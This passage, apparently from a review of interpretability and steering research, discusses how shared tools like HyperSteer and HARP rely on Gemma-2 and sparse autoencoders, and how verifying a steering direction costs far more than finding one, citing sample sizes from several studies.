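Shared tools also exist for only a few models. HyperSteer, HARP and the comparison by Yang and colleagues all use Gemma-2, a 2024 model family with public SAEs and a ready-made set of concepts. Researchers who rely on shared tools are therefore likely to study older models, and their findings may not apply to current ones.

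Checking a result can cost far more than producing it, so a researcher who can afford only the 25 pairs will have a direction but little evidence of what it does. Yang and colleagues ran their more expensive side-effect tests on only 50 of their 500 concepts. In Karvonen, Ong and colleagues' study, explaining a single behaviour took 5 to 15 experiments with 30 responses each, or 150 to 450 responses, before anyone judged the explanation. HARP's steering test tried seven strengths for each concept and used a language model to rate every output.
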